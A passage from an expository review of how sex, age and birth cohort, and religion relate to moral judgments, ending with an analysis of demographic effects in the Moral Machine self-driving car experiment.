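Hormones do not offer a simple explanation either. American students with naturally higher testosterone were less sensitive to moral norms. But when researchers randomly assigned students to receive testosterone or a placebo through the nose, those who received testosterone became more sensitive to norms.

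### The typical gap and the largest ones

Men and women differ less in their general values than in their judgments of dilemmas. *Sex differences in value priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) combined 127 samples with 77,528 people from 70 countries. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, while women gave more to benevolence (the welfare of people close to them), universalism (the welfare of everyone) and, less consistently, security. The sexes did not differ on tradition or conformity. The median difference was d = 0.15, and the largest, for power, was 0.32. Sex typically explained less variance in values than age and much less than culture.

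The median gap implies a 94% overlap, close to the 97% that Hanel and colleagues found for the sexes using a different calculation and a broader set of questions. The table shows the median gap alongside the larger differences.

| Difference | Higher average | d | Overlap | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten values | Varies | 0.15 | 94% | 0.6% |
| Care, Atari and colleagues' second sample | Women | 0.27 | 89% | 1.8% |
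| Importance of power | Men | 0.32 | 87% | 2.5% |
| Care, Atari and colleagues' first sample | Women | 0.45 | 82% | 4.8% |
| Willingness to sacrifice one person for several | Men | 0.52 | 79% | 6.3% |
| Aversion to causing harm in dilemmas | Women | 0.57 | 78% | 7.5% |

Even for aversion to causing harm, more than 92% of the variance is among people of the same sex. If a woman and a man were chosen at random, the woman would be more averse about 66% of the time. Small gaps on several measures can add up to a larger overall difference.

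The gap between men and women on abortion is large for a sex difference, but most disagreement is still within each sex. If we count everyone in Gallup's poll who did not call abortion acceptable as against it, two women picked at random disagree 49% of the time and two men 48%. A woman and a man disagree 51% of the time, compared with 65% for a Democrat and a Republican.

### Whether men vary more than women

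Men and women could also differ in how much they vary around their averages, which would matter mainly among the strictest and most lenient people. *Greater Male Variability in Cooperation* tests for such a difference in cooperation by combining the raw data of 40 samples. The 8,123 participants took part in experiments where helping the group could conflict with self-interest. Men and women cooperated equally on average, but men's behavior varied more.

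This does not show that men's moral judgments vary more. Cooperation in these experiments depends partly on what people expect others to do, so two people with the same moral views may act differently because only one trusts the group. Men also do not vary more on every trait. For example, the evidence that they vary more in impulsivity is weak.

Moral questionnaires can also create a false difference in spread between the sexes. Zakharin and Bates found that the most common care scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to record stronger concern. Since women score higher on average, this ceiling compresses their scores more than men's.

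Suppose that women and men have the same true spread, and that men's average is 1 standard deviation below the highest possible score and women's is 0.7 below. If everyone who would exceed the maximum receives the maximum, the variance of men's scores will be about 18% larger than women's, but the gap between the averages will shrink only from d = 0.30 to 0.29.

Yes/no questions cannot show whether men or women vary more in their moral judgments, because the spread of answers depends entirely on the percentage who say yes. In Gallup's poll, women's answers on abortion vary slightly more than men's, but only because women are closer to an even split. A fair test needs a scale wide enough that answers do not bunch at either end. It also needs separate estimates of measurement error for women and men, because a group that answers less consistently would also appear more varied.

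## Age and birth cohort

Young and old people also differ in their moral judgments, but age is unlike sex because everyone who lives long enough moves from one group to the other. Younger Americans, for example, are more accepting of abortion than older ones. They might become less accepting as they age, or they might keep their views for life.

Researchers distinguish three possible influences on moral views. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older. A cohort effect is a lasting influence that comes from when someone was born, for example from the norms they grew up with. A period effect comes from events around the time of the survey, such as a court ruling or public debate, that may shift people's views. If it shifts young people's views more than old people's, it can widen the gap between them for a few years.

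### Why the three are hard to separate

A person's age equals the survey year minus their birth year, so researchers cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

Suppose acceptance of an act changes by *a* points for each year of age, *c* points for each later year of birth and *p* points for each later survey year. Researchers can make three comparisons, each of which mixes two of these effects.

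| Comparison | What stays fixed | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| People one year apart in age, in one survey | Survey year | *a* − *c* |
| The same cohort, one year later | Birth year | *a* + *p* |
| People of the same age, in surveys one year apart | Age | *p* + *c* |

The third difference is always the second minus the first, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. Suppose that in every survey acceptance is half a point lower for each extra year of age, and that acceptance within each cohort stays the same over time. The whole gap could be a cohort effect (*c* = 0.5, with *a* and *p* both zero). But aging could also lower everyone's acceptance by half a point a year while a period effect raises it by the same amount (*a* = −0.5, *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0). Both explanations predict the same answers in every survey, so more data would not distinguish them. To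 separate the effects, researchers have to assume something about one of them, for example that it is zero.

This problem affects only steady trends. If a cohort's views suddenly change direction, constant aging cannot be the reason.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

Older people are less willing to harm one person to save several. In *Age differences in moral judgment*, McNair, Okan and colleagues (2019) gave 26 dilemmas to 152 Americans aged 18 to 25 and 150 aged 55 to 81. On average, the younger group would make the sacrifice in 14.3 dilemmas and the older group in 10.4, a gap of d = 0.52, and the two groups' scores overlapped by 79%. McNair and colleagues describe the older group as more deontological, meaning more inclined to follow a rule against harming people even when breaking it would save lives. The older participants also differed more from each other, with a variance about 47% larger.

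In a second experiment, 150 younger and 136 older people judged eight dilemmas, four involving deaths and four involving lesser harms such as losing money. The age gap was d = 0.56, but it fell to roughly 0.34 after adjustment for sex, education, religion and politics. The four fatal dilemmas had produced the largest age gaps in the first experiment, so they were likely to produce a gap again. The other four still produced an unadjusted gap of about 0.30.

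The size of the gap also depends on the question. When participants rated how morally acceptable each sacrifice was, instead of saying whether they would make it, the gap was 0.41 in the first experiment and only 0.07 in the second. Older people's reluctance to act therefore seems better established than an age difference in what people think is permissible.

Older participants also reported more unpleasant feelings about the dilemmas, which statistically accounted for part of the gap. But they rated their feelings after deciding, so their decisions may have influenced how they felt.

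McNair and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between generations could explain their results. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman tested this in three ways in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (2018). Older people accepted fewer sacrifices than younger people in a single survey, people surveyed again after eight years showed no overall change, and a newer sample accepted more sacrifices than an earlier sample of the same age. They conclude that younger cohorts increasingly favor the sacrifice.

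A difference between birth cohorts is the simplest explanation, but the third result adds less support for it than it seems to, because it follows from the first two. If older people accept fewer sacrifices and individuals don't change over time, a newer sample of the same age should accept more. The third result is a check on the first two, but it can't rule out that aging made the panel less accepting while changes in society made it more accepting. Those two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly over the eight years, which is possible but not very likely.

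### Moral foundations and moral identity

Age explains very little of the variation in people's moral foundations scores. In Graham and colleagues' first study, its average effect was smaller than gender's, which was 0.09, so age accounted for less than 1% of the variance in a typical score.

McNair and colleagues found a larger gap in moral idealism, which they measured with statements such as "If an action could harm an innocent other, then it should not be done". Older participants scored about 0.38 standard deviations higher. This gap is larger than the one for the foundations partly because the two studies compared ages differently. Graham and colleagues' figure is for an age difference of one standard deviation, while McNair and colleagues' two groups were about 40 years apart, or a little over two standard deviations. An effect of 0.09 would grow to about d = 0.2 over that age difference.

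Age also has a small association with moral identity, which is how much people care about being moral rather than what they judge to be right. Paruzel-Czachura and McHugh (2026), in *Who Cares more about having moral traits?*, measured two sides of it in 67 countries. Within countries, older people scored slightly higher on both internalization (how central moral traits are to their view of themselves) and symbolization (how much they want others to see those traits).

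Young and old participants have to be compared within countries because symbolization was also higher in more collectivist countries, where populations tend to be younger. Pooling all participants could therefore hide or even reverse the effect of age. The cultural difference appeared only among younger participants, so the gap between young and old cannot be the same everywhere. Aging alone would produce that pattern only if its effect differed between cultures.

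Moral universalism, which is how equally people treat strangers and those close to them, has a more uniform relationship with age. Cappelen and colleagues report in *Universalism* that the correlation is essentially the same in rich and poor countries. This is some evidence for an effect of aging, because generations in those countries grew up in very different conditions. But the evidence is weak, since changes such as the spread of schooling have reached both groups of countries.

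### Same-sex relationships since 1973

Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all (the *homosex* item). The percentage answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018 (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021, *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*).

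Kranjac and Wagmiller divided this rise in acceptance into change within cohorts, as people born in the same year gave different answers later on, and cohort replacement, as older people died and more accepting young people entered the survey. To separate the two, they estimated how acceptance varied with survey year and birth year together. They multiplied the survey-year estimate by the length of the period to get the change within cohorts, and the birth-year estimate by the change in respondents' average birth year to get the change from replacement.

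| Period | Change within cohorts, in percentage points | Cohort replacement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Kranjac and Wagmiller point out that this does not separate age from the other effects. In the notation above, change within cohorts reflects *a* + *p*, and cohort replacement reflects *c* − *a*. Some of the differences between cohorts also come from characteristics such as education, political views and religious attendance. Adjusting for these characteristics reduced the contribution of cohort replacement over the whole series by 46%.

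Acceptance in a typical cohort fell by about a quarter of a point a year before 1991 and then rose by slightly more than a point a year. People aged at the same pace throughout, so the reversal must reflect a change in the times or in the effect of aging itself.

Allen Downey's *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* notes that older people are more disapproving of homosexuality, yet disapproval declines with age in almost every cohort. Someone who looked at only one survey and assumed that young people would grow into their elders' views would have predicted change in the wrong direction.

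Cohort replacement accounted for 8.2 points of the rise in acceptance between 2002 and 2018. If respondents' average age stayed the same, their average birth year rose by 16 years, which implies about half a point more acceptance for each later year of birth. People born 40 years apart would then differ by about 20 points in the same survey. The average cohort became 21 points more accepting over those 16 years, so by 2018 it was about as accepting as people born 40 years later had been in 2002.

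Disagreement within each cohort was larger still. If acceptance in 2018 was 48% among people born 20 years before the average respondent and 68% among those born 20 years after, two random members of the older cohort would disagree 50% of the time and two of the younger cohort 44%. One person from each would disagree 51% of the time, so a 40-year gap in birth year is little help in predicting whether two people agree.

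Actual age groups show a similar pattern. In Gallup's May 2024 poll, 72% of the youngest of three age groups called same-sex relations morally acceptable, compared with 67% of the middle group and 57% of the oldest. If everyone else counts as opposed, two people picked at random from the oldest group would disagree 49% of the time, slightly more often than one from the oldest and one from the youngest (47%).

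Most Americans choose one of the two extreme answers when the General Social Survey asks about same-sex relations. Among people who chose one of the four answers, 86% chose either "always wrong" or "not wrong at all" in 1973, and 90% did in 2022. Over that period, the share choosing "not wrong at all" rose from 12% to 58%, and the chance that only one of two random Americans would choose it grew from 21% to 49%. Younger cohorts were more accepting throughout, but disagreement was lower in 1973 because most of the country thought same-sex relations were wrong to some degree.

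Gallup found in May 2026 that 62% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, down from a peak in the early 2020s. The replacement of older people by younger ones is unlikely to explain a fall within a few years, because it is slow and has pushed acceptance up for decades. A period effect is more plausible.

Other judgments about sex have changed differently. Downey's *Sexual morality* found that, in the same survey data, the percentage calling premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to 20% in 2024. More than 70% of people born in 1900 held this view, compared with about 10% of those born in the 2000s. The period effect was only about 8 points from peak to trough. Nearly everyone condemns extramarital sex, and that has barely changed in 50 years.

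Downey's model estimates effects for birth year and survey year but has no separate term for age. If people become stricter about premarital sex as they grow older, some of that change would count as a difference between cohorts. The 60-point gap between people born in 1900 and those born in 2000 is also larger than the gap between young and old in any one year, because the first group had left the survey by 1990 and the second joined in 2018.

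### How age bands change the size of the gap

Researchers who study age often compare only the youngest adults with the oldest. McNair and colleagues say this design is common because it increases statistical power. Leaving out middle-aged adults also makes the age gap larger, just as leaving out moderates makes the gap between liberals and conservatives larger.

Suppose ages are evenly spread and a moral judgment becomes steadily stricter with age, at a correlation of 0.2. Age then explains 4% of the variance in that judgment across the whole population. The table shows what researchers would find by comparing different parts of that population.

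| Groups compared | d | Overlap | Share of variance between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring tenths | 0.07 | 97% | 0.1% |
| Younger and older half | 0.35 | 86% | 3% |
| Youngest and oldest third | 0.47 | 81% | 5% |
| Youngest and oldest tenth | 0.64 | 75% | 9% |

The relationship between age and judgment is the same in every row. Age explains 4% of the variation in judgment across everyone, but more than twice that share when only the youngest and oldest tenths are compared, because that comparison leaves out the 80% of people in the middle.

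Hanel and colleagues compared how much the oldest and youngest of ten birth cohorts valued stimulation, and found a 65% overlap. This corresponds to d = 0.9, with the difference between the two cohorts accounting for 17% of the variance among their members. If the importance of stimulation declined steadily with age, age would explain only about 8% of the variance among respondents in all ten cohorts.

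The exaggeration is smaller in McNair and colleagues' first experiment, because their older group started at 55. Their two groups differed by 0.52 standard deviations, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. If acceptance declined steadily with age and ages were spread evenly from 18 to 80, age would explain about 5% of the variance across all adults.

But moral views don't always shift evenly from one age group to the next. About two thirds of the age gap on abortion in Gallup's 2026 poll is between the youngest and middle groups, while two thirds of the gap on same-sex relations in 2024 is between the middle and oldest groups. A study that compared only the youngest and oldest groups would miss this difference.

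## Religion and religiosity

Surveys measure both religious affiliation and religiosity. Affiliation is the tradition or denomination a person belongs to, such as Catholicism or Islam. Religiosity is how devout the person is, which researchers measure with questions such as how often the person attends services. A Catholic who goes to Mass every morning and one who goes only for weddings have the same affiliation but very different religiosity. A study that compares denominations counts the difference between these two people as variation within a group.

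Grouping people by religion and by religiosity can give very different gaps in moral judgment. In a Pew survey of 25 countries (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*), people who said religion was very important in their lives were generally more likely than others to call various behaviors wrong. Protestants and Catholics in the same country mostly held similar views. In Canada, for example, 16% of Protestants and 15% of Catholics called divorce morally unacceptable.

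Some of the largest religious differences in moral judgment in the United States are within Protestantism. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) covers 15 behaviors, using surveys of 3,605 and 8,937 adults. Abortion was called wrong by 60% of Protestants and 55% of Catholics, a gap of 5 points. Among white Protestants, 78% of evangelicals and 39% of non-evangelicals called it wrong, a gap of 39 points. If the two groups in each comparison were equally large, the difference between them would account for 0.3% of the variation in answers among Protestants and Catholics, and 16% among white Protestants.

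Evangelicals differ from other Protestants in doctrine and politics as well as in devoutness. People who belong to no denomination also differ among themselves. Among Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular", 39% say viewing pornography is wrong, compared with 11% of atheists. This 28-point gap is about three times the gap between Protestants and Catholics.

A rough calculation also suggests that devotion can matter more than denomination. If religiosity correlated at only 0.2 with some moral judgment within one denomination, members one standard deviation more devout than average would differ from those one standard deviation less devout by d = 0.41. Denominations in Hanel and colleagues' data overlap by 91% on average, which corresponds to d = 0.23, although that average includes subjects such as trust in science.

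### Values and moral foundations

Saroglou and Craninx (2020), in *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care*, reviewed how religiosity relates to what people value. For Schwartz's values, they drew on 42 samples with more than 22,000 participants. The more religious participants gave more importance to tradition and conformity, and less to hedonism, stimulation and autonomy. They also valued benevolence slightly more, but religiosity was unrelated to universalism, the value that covers the welfare of everyone.

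Religiosity was most strongly associated with tradition, followed by hedonism. Saroglou and Craninx describe its associations with tradition, conformity, autonomy, stimulation and hedonism as at least twice as large as its association with benevolence. Because the variance explained is the square of the correlation, religiosity accounts for at least four times as much of the variance in those values as in benevolence. The result for tradition is partly circular, because the measure of tradition includes the word "devout".

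For the moral foundations, they combined 44 samples with 41,023 participants, mostly from the United States. They gave every sample equal weight so that the two largest, with 60% of the participants, did not dominate the averages. The table converts their correlations the same way as those for political ideology.

| Foundation | Correlation with religiosity | Between-group share | Overlap | Share in the United States | Share in other Western countries |
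|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.09 | 1% | 93% | 1% | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.02 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 7% | 79% | 8% | 4% |
| Authority | 0.31 | 10% | 74% | 12% | 3% |
| Purity | 0.51 | 26% | 55% | 30% | 14% |

In Castilla-Estévez's meta-analysis, religiosity accounts for about twice as much of the variance in purity as political ideology does, but for less of the variance in authority. Almost three quarters of the variance in purity remains among equally religious people.

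Some of the correlation between religiosity and purity arises because one of the questionnaire's purity items mentions God. The correlation was 0.45 with that item in a Belgian study by Saroglou and a colleague, and 0.32 without it in two other studies, which correspond to 20% and 10% of the variation in purity scores. The samples differed, so the item may not explain the whole drop, but including it clearly exaggerates how much religiosity predicts other concerns about purity.

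The correlations also vary a good deal between populations. Saroglou and Craninx calculate that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70 for purity, and from −0.08 to 0.26 for care. The correlation with care was larger in samples with more women, while the correlations with loyalty and authority were larger in samples with more men.

The kind of religiosity also matters. People who scored higher on fundamentalism, which includes taking scripture literally, scored slightly lower on fairness (−0.13) and no higher on care. People who scored higher on spirituality scored higher on both fairness (0.19) and care (0.30). The zero for fairness may therefore combine opposite tendencies among religious people, although the spirituality figures come from only three samples.

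### Which subjects divide believers from nonbelievers

If religiosity correlates much more strongly with concern for purity than with concern for care or fairness, the gaps between more and less religious people should be large on sexual matters and small on harm, theft and unfairness. Abortion and assisted dying involve harm, but religious people may also see them as violations of the sanctity of life, so the gaps on these issues should be large too.

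As a test of this, the table compares Christians with the religiously unaffiliated, using figures from Evans and Corichi's *Appendix* of detailed results. The between-group share is calculated as if the two groups were equally large.

| Behavior | Christians who call it wrong | Unaffiliated who call it wrong | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 51% | 13% | 17% |
| Assisted dying | 46% | 12% | 14% |
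| Abortion | 59% | 23% | 13% |
| Viewing pornography | 62% | 28% | 12% |
| Spanking children | 16% | 37% | 6% |
| Divorce | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Married people having an affair | 92% | 87% | 0.7% |
| Using contraceptives | 9% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The death penalty | 32% | 37% | 0.3% |

The four largest gaps between Christians and the unaffiliated are on the expected subjects. The two groups barely differ on affairs and contraception, which are also sexual matters, because most people in each condemn affairs and accept contraception. Whether an act concerns sex is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap unless the act is also controversial.

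Religiosity has only a small average association with care, but religious and nonreligious people differ on some kinds of harm. Unaffiliated Americans are more likely than Christians to condemn the death penalty and spanking, with a 21-point gap on spanking.

In Hanel and colleagues' World Values Survey data, the smallest overlap between denominations was on violence rather than sexual conduct, which seems to contradict the expected pattern. But Evangelicals averaged 1.77 and Hindus 3.59 on the ten-point scale, both well toward the "never justifiable" end, and part of that difference may reflect country rather than religion.

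Evans and Corichi left out acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as murder and stealing. Their data therefore don't measure the gap between religious and nonreligious people on theft, though it can hardly be large. The two groups can agree that stealing is wrong and still disagree about whether someone may steal to prevent something worse.

### Breaking a rule for a good result

*Religiosity, political orientation, and consequentialist moral thinking* (Piazza and Sousa, 2014) reports three studies with 349, 147 and 192 Americans. In the first, participants judged whether each of 13 acts that break a moral rule, such as lying and stealing, was never permissible, permissible if it served a greater good, or obligatory if it did. More religious participants were less willing to make exceptions, and so were more conservative ones. Other traits, such as sensitivity to disgust, did not explain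 the result.

In the second study, breaking a rule would prevent a worse violation, or more violations, of the same rule, as when one lie stops several others. Participants who were more religious were again more reluctant to approve of breaking the rule. They seem to have treated it as a limit on what a person may do, whatever the effect on the total number of violations. In the third study, religious participants were also less permissive about two transgressions that harmed no one.

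Other work supports the finding. *Everything that I command you, you shall be careful to do* describes research in which religious people explaining why an act was wrong were more likely to cite a rule, such as the one against breaking a contract, than the act's harmful effects. Saroglou and Craninx list 27 studies of religion and rule-based morality, about half of them American. Most, including studies of sacrificial dilemmas in Romania and Israel, link religiosity or a form of it to stricter adherence to rules.

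In one of the larger tests, McPhetres and colleagues combined three studies with 1,207 Americans and estimated aversion to causing harm separately from concern for outcomes. More religious participants were more averse to harm and less concerned with outcomes. Men and women, by contrast, differed mainly in aversion to harm. An earlier Canadian study of 112 people found only the greater aversion to harm, so the evidence that religious people are less concerned with outcomes is less secure.

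In experiments by Piazza and Landy, the link between religiosity and rule-based judgment came from the belief that God is the only source of morality. Someone who believes this may think that people have no authority to weigh one life against five. Rigid or unreflective thinking does not seem to explain the link, since McPhetres and colleagues found that it shrank when participants were less able to reflect.

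However, a British study of 86 experts found no association between religiosity and attitudes toward harming one person to help others. In a Belgian study of 177 people, religious participants were more likely to put rules such as honesty ahead of helping someone, but only when the consequences for that person were not severe.

The review reports the direction of these associations but not their size, so the share of variation that lies between groups can't be calculated from them. The largest study, by Banerjee, Huebner and Hauser, had 8,900 participants judge 145 acts and also found more rule-based judgment among religious people. But its title describes intuitive moral judgments as "robust across variation in gender, education, politics and religion", so the difference may have been small.

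### Dissent inside denominations

Even on the most divisive subjects, many members of a denomination disagree with its majority. The table shows each American group's majority view, with the percentage who hold the opposite view in parentheses. "Not wrong" includes people who say the behavior is not a moral issue.

| Group | Abortion | Homosexuality | Assisted dying | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
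| White evangelical Protestants | Wrong (22%) | Wrong (27%) | Wrong (38%) | Not wrong (20%) |
| Other white Protestants | Not wrong (39%) | Not wrong (34%) | Not wrong (25%) | Not wrong (26%) |
| Black Protestants | Not wrong (47%) | Wrong (43%) | Wrong (48%) | Not wrong (46%) |
| White Catholics | Wrong (44%) | Not wrong (39%) | Not wrong (39%) | Not wrong (35%) |
| Hispanic Catholics | Wrong (44%) | Not wrong (26%) | Not wrong (40%) | Not wrong (43%) |
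| Jews | Not wrong (21%) | Not wrong (23%) | Not wrong (23%) | Not wrong (42%) |
| Religiously unaffiliated | Not wrong (23%) | Not wrong (13%) | Not wrong (12%) | Not wrong (37%) |

In 16 of the 28 cases, at least a third of the group disagrees with its majority. The figures for Jews are rough because the survey that asked about homosexuality included only 183 Jewish respondents and had a margin of error of about 12 points for them.

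Two randomly chosen Catholics would have about a 50% chance of disagreeing on whether abortion is wrong. A Catholic and a white evangelical would have a slightly lower chance, about 47%, because white evangelicals are less divided than Catholics. A white evangelical and an unaffiliated person would have a 65% chance of disagreeing, the same as a Democrat and a Republican in Gallup's poll.

Some of this dissent comes from people who don't see the subject as a moral one. Among white evangelicals, 7% call abortion morally acceptable, while 15% say it is not a moral issue. If a survey offered only "acceptable" and "wrong", that 15% would have to choose one, and the measured level of dissent could change with their choice.

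A church's official teaching can predict its members' moral judgments even less well than their majority view does. The Catholic Church condemns contraception and in vitro fertilization, but only 13% of American Catholics call contraception wrong, and 15% say the same of in vitro fertilization.

### Separating religion from country

Differences between countries can also inflate the gaps between denominations in international comparisons, because most Muslims and most Protestants live in different countries. Suppose that 80% of people in one country and 20% in another condemn some act, whatever their religion. If 90% of the Muslims live in the first country and 90% of the Protestants in the second, 74% of all Muslims will condemn the act but only 26% of all Protestants. The pooled gap is 48 points, even though Muslims and Protestants condemn the act at the same rate within each country.

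Views on abortion differ widely between countries, even among people of the same religion. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among European Christians, the figure ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. Most religiously unaffiliated people in Brazil and South Africa also call it wrong, a larger share than among Spanish Christians.

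Several studies have tried to separate the influence of religion from that of nation by treating each religious group within a country as a separate unit. *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) compared 121 such groups from 56 nations on 16 questions about personal values and values for children. Nations had much more influence than global religions. Minkov and Kaasa (2022), in *Do religions account for important cultural differences?*, found the same for 100 groups in 27 African countries, using questions on subjects such as gender equality, homophobia and the role of religion in politics. When they sorted the groups into clusters with similar views, all but one of the 100 fell into a cluster with other groups from the same country, and no cluster united members of one religion across countries.

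Minkov and Kaasa conclude that the effect of religion is negligible, but their clusters alone cannot establish this. If Christians and Muslims averaged 50 and 52 on some scale in one country and 60 and 62 in another, a cluster analysis would pair the groups by country even though Muslims scored higher in both. Minkov and Kaasa also found that differences between religions within a country were usually not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence, although such differences are also hard to detect when religious groups are small.

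White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, found a more lasting influence of religion. They used a version of FST to compare the answers of 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared both a religious tradition and a level of commitment were more alike than people who differed in both, within countries as well as between them. The similarity among members of a religion remained after they controlled for demographics and for geographic and linguistic distance between groups. Country was still the stronger predictor. Their result is compatible with small average differences between denominations, because they considered commitment as well as affiliation.

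Within one country, some differences between denominations are small and others are large. American Protestants and Catholics are only 6 percentage points apart on divorce, but 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics call homosexuality wrong. *A Threat to the Occident?* compared Muslim immigrants with Christian and nonreligious natives in each of four Western European countries. Muslims gave the most importance to tradition, conformity and security, and nonreligious natives gave the least. Only the Muslims were immigrants, so part of the gap may come from the countries they left.

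Moral judgments can also differ by ethnicity within a single denomination. Among American Catholics, 26% of Hispanics and 3% of whites call drinking alcohol wrong. The difference reverses for homosexuality, which 26% of Hispanic Catholics and 39% of white Catholics call wrong. A gap between Catholics and Protestants therefore depends partly on the ethnic makeup of each group.

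## Respondents' demographics in the Moral Machine experiment

Studies of moral differences by party, sex, age and religion usually cover only one or two of these at a time, and their questions differ. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare, gave everyone the same kinds of choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It also analyzes the answers of 492,921 visitors who completed an optional survey about their age, sex, education, income, religion and political views.

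### Thirteen crashes

In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and it is about to kill one of two groups of one to five characters. The visitor sees a picture of both outcomes and clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

A session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six attributes of the characters (sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number), and the remaining one is random. A dilemma about sex might have two female doctors on one side and two male doctors on the other. In a dilemma about number, one side has the same characters as the other plus at least one more. The website also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. These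 three bring the total to nine attributes.

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability of sparing a character when that attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. They treated each dilemma as two observations, one for each side, and scored a side 1 if the visitor spared it and 0 if not. The AMCE for age is the average score of the younger sides minus the average score of the older sides. Because the website set the other attributes at random, younger characters were as likely as older ones to be passengers or to be crossing illegally. Some situations appeared more often than others by design, so the researchers reweighted the answers.

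The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger characters in about 74.5% of the dilemmas that pitted them against older ones. A visitor who spares one side sacrifices the other, so if visitors spare the younger side with probability *p*, they spare the older side with probability 1 − *p*, and the AMCE is the difference, 2*p* − 1. The strongest preference, for humans over pets, had an AMCE of 0.58, or 79% of choices. The preference for letting the car stay on course had an AMCE of only 0.06, or 53%.

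These figures depend partly on the design. The website later added a few dilemmas in which both groups were alike in an attribute such as age, but the main analysis left them out. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the AMCEs of five attributes, including age, even though nobody's preferences would have changed.

### Six characteristics at once

Awad and colleagues then tested whether the six survey characteristics predicted visitors' choices. For each attribute, they ran a regression in which the outcome was 1 if the respondent chose the generally preferred side, for example by sparing the women, and 0 otherwise. Each regression included all six characteristics because they were correlated. Female respondents were more likely to be young, for instance, so a comparison of men and women alone could have reflected a difference in age.

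Awad and colleagues report that every coefficient was below 0.1 and that the most notable ones were for sex and religiosity. The table lists the coefficients they describe in the article or a manuscript version of it. Since the AMCE is 2*p* − 1, a difference between respondents is twice as large on the AMCE scale as in *p*.

| Respondents | Preference | Coefficient | Difference in AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
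| Men compared with women | Women over men | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Men compared with women | Humans over pets | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| One standard deviation more religious | Humans over pets | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| One standard deviation more religious | Legal over illegal crossers | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| One standard deviation more religious | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| One standard deviation more religious | Fit over less fit characters | −0.06 | −0.12 |

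The published article mentions only the sex difference in sparing women and the link between religiosity and sparing humans, and it gives both in misleading units. Awad and colleagues write in the article that men were "0.06%" less inclined to spare women, and in the manuscript they call this 0.06 of a percentage point. But the outcome in the regression is either 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 is a difference of 0.06 in probability, or six percentage points.

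The sample size confirms this. If each of the 492,921 respondents judged two dilemmas about the characters' sex and about 70% of respondents were men, the gap between men's and women's answers would have a standard error of at least 0.11 percentage points. A true gap of 0.06 points would be about half that, so no one would single it out as notable.

The doubling also matters when comparing the effects of respondents' characteristics with the effects of the characters' characteristics. If women spared the female side in 60% of dilemmas and men in 54%, their AMCEs would be 0.20 and 0.08. The gap of 0.12 would be about a quarter of the 0.49 effect of a character's youth. Comparing the raw coefficient of 0.06 with 0.49 would make the gap seem half as large, at about an eighth.

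A six-point gap is still small. Between two groups of equal size, it accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in answers, compared with about 3% for the 17-point gap between women and men on abortion in Gallup's poll.

The link between religiosity and sparing humans is stronger than it looks from its coefficient. Visitors spared humans over pets in about 79% of dilemmas, so people one standard deviation more religious than average would do so in about 88%, and people one standard deviation less religious in about 70%. Religiosity would then account for about 5% of the variance in single answers, which is hard to call negligible.

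Some of the association between religiosity and the preference for humans over pets may come from differences between countries. Awad and colleagues adjusted for the other five characteristics and for features of the dilemma, but they list no adjustment for country. The coefficient therefore mixes differences between religious and nonreligious people in the same country with differences between countries. For example, visitors from a cluster of mostly Latin American countries had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than visitors from elsewhere.

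### No reversed preferences

In a separate analysis, Awad and colleagues split respondents into two groups by each characteristic and calculated the nine AMCEs for each group. For age, politics and religiosity, they compared the top and bottom quarters. For income, they compared people earning more than $80,000 a year with those earning less than $10,000. For education, they compared people with graduate degrees with those with no more than vocational training or high school.

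No demographic characteristic divided respondents into groups with opposite preferences. Conservatives and progressives, for example, both spared the young more often than the old. Men and women both favored female characters, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes men as only slightly less inclined to do so.

Leaving out people in the middle tends to widen the gap between two groups, as it does for liberals and conservatives on moral foundations. This design therefore had a fairly good chance of revealing a reversal. By comparison, visitors favored female characters in nearly all countries.

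Two groups can share a preference, however, and still differ greatly in its strength. If one group spared the younger side in 51% of dilemmas and another did so in 99%, both would favor the young. A shared preference also does not mean that the members of a group agree. Visitors as a whole strongly favored the young, yet about a quarter of their choices spared the older side.

### What small coefficients leave open

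Awad and colleagues present these results under the heading "Individual variations" and call them "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers". But their regressions measure differences between demographic groups, which are only part of the differences between individuals. People could disagree deeply about whom to spare even if sex, age, politics and religion did not predict their choices.

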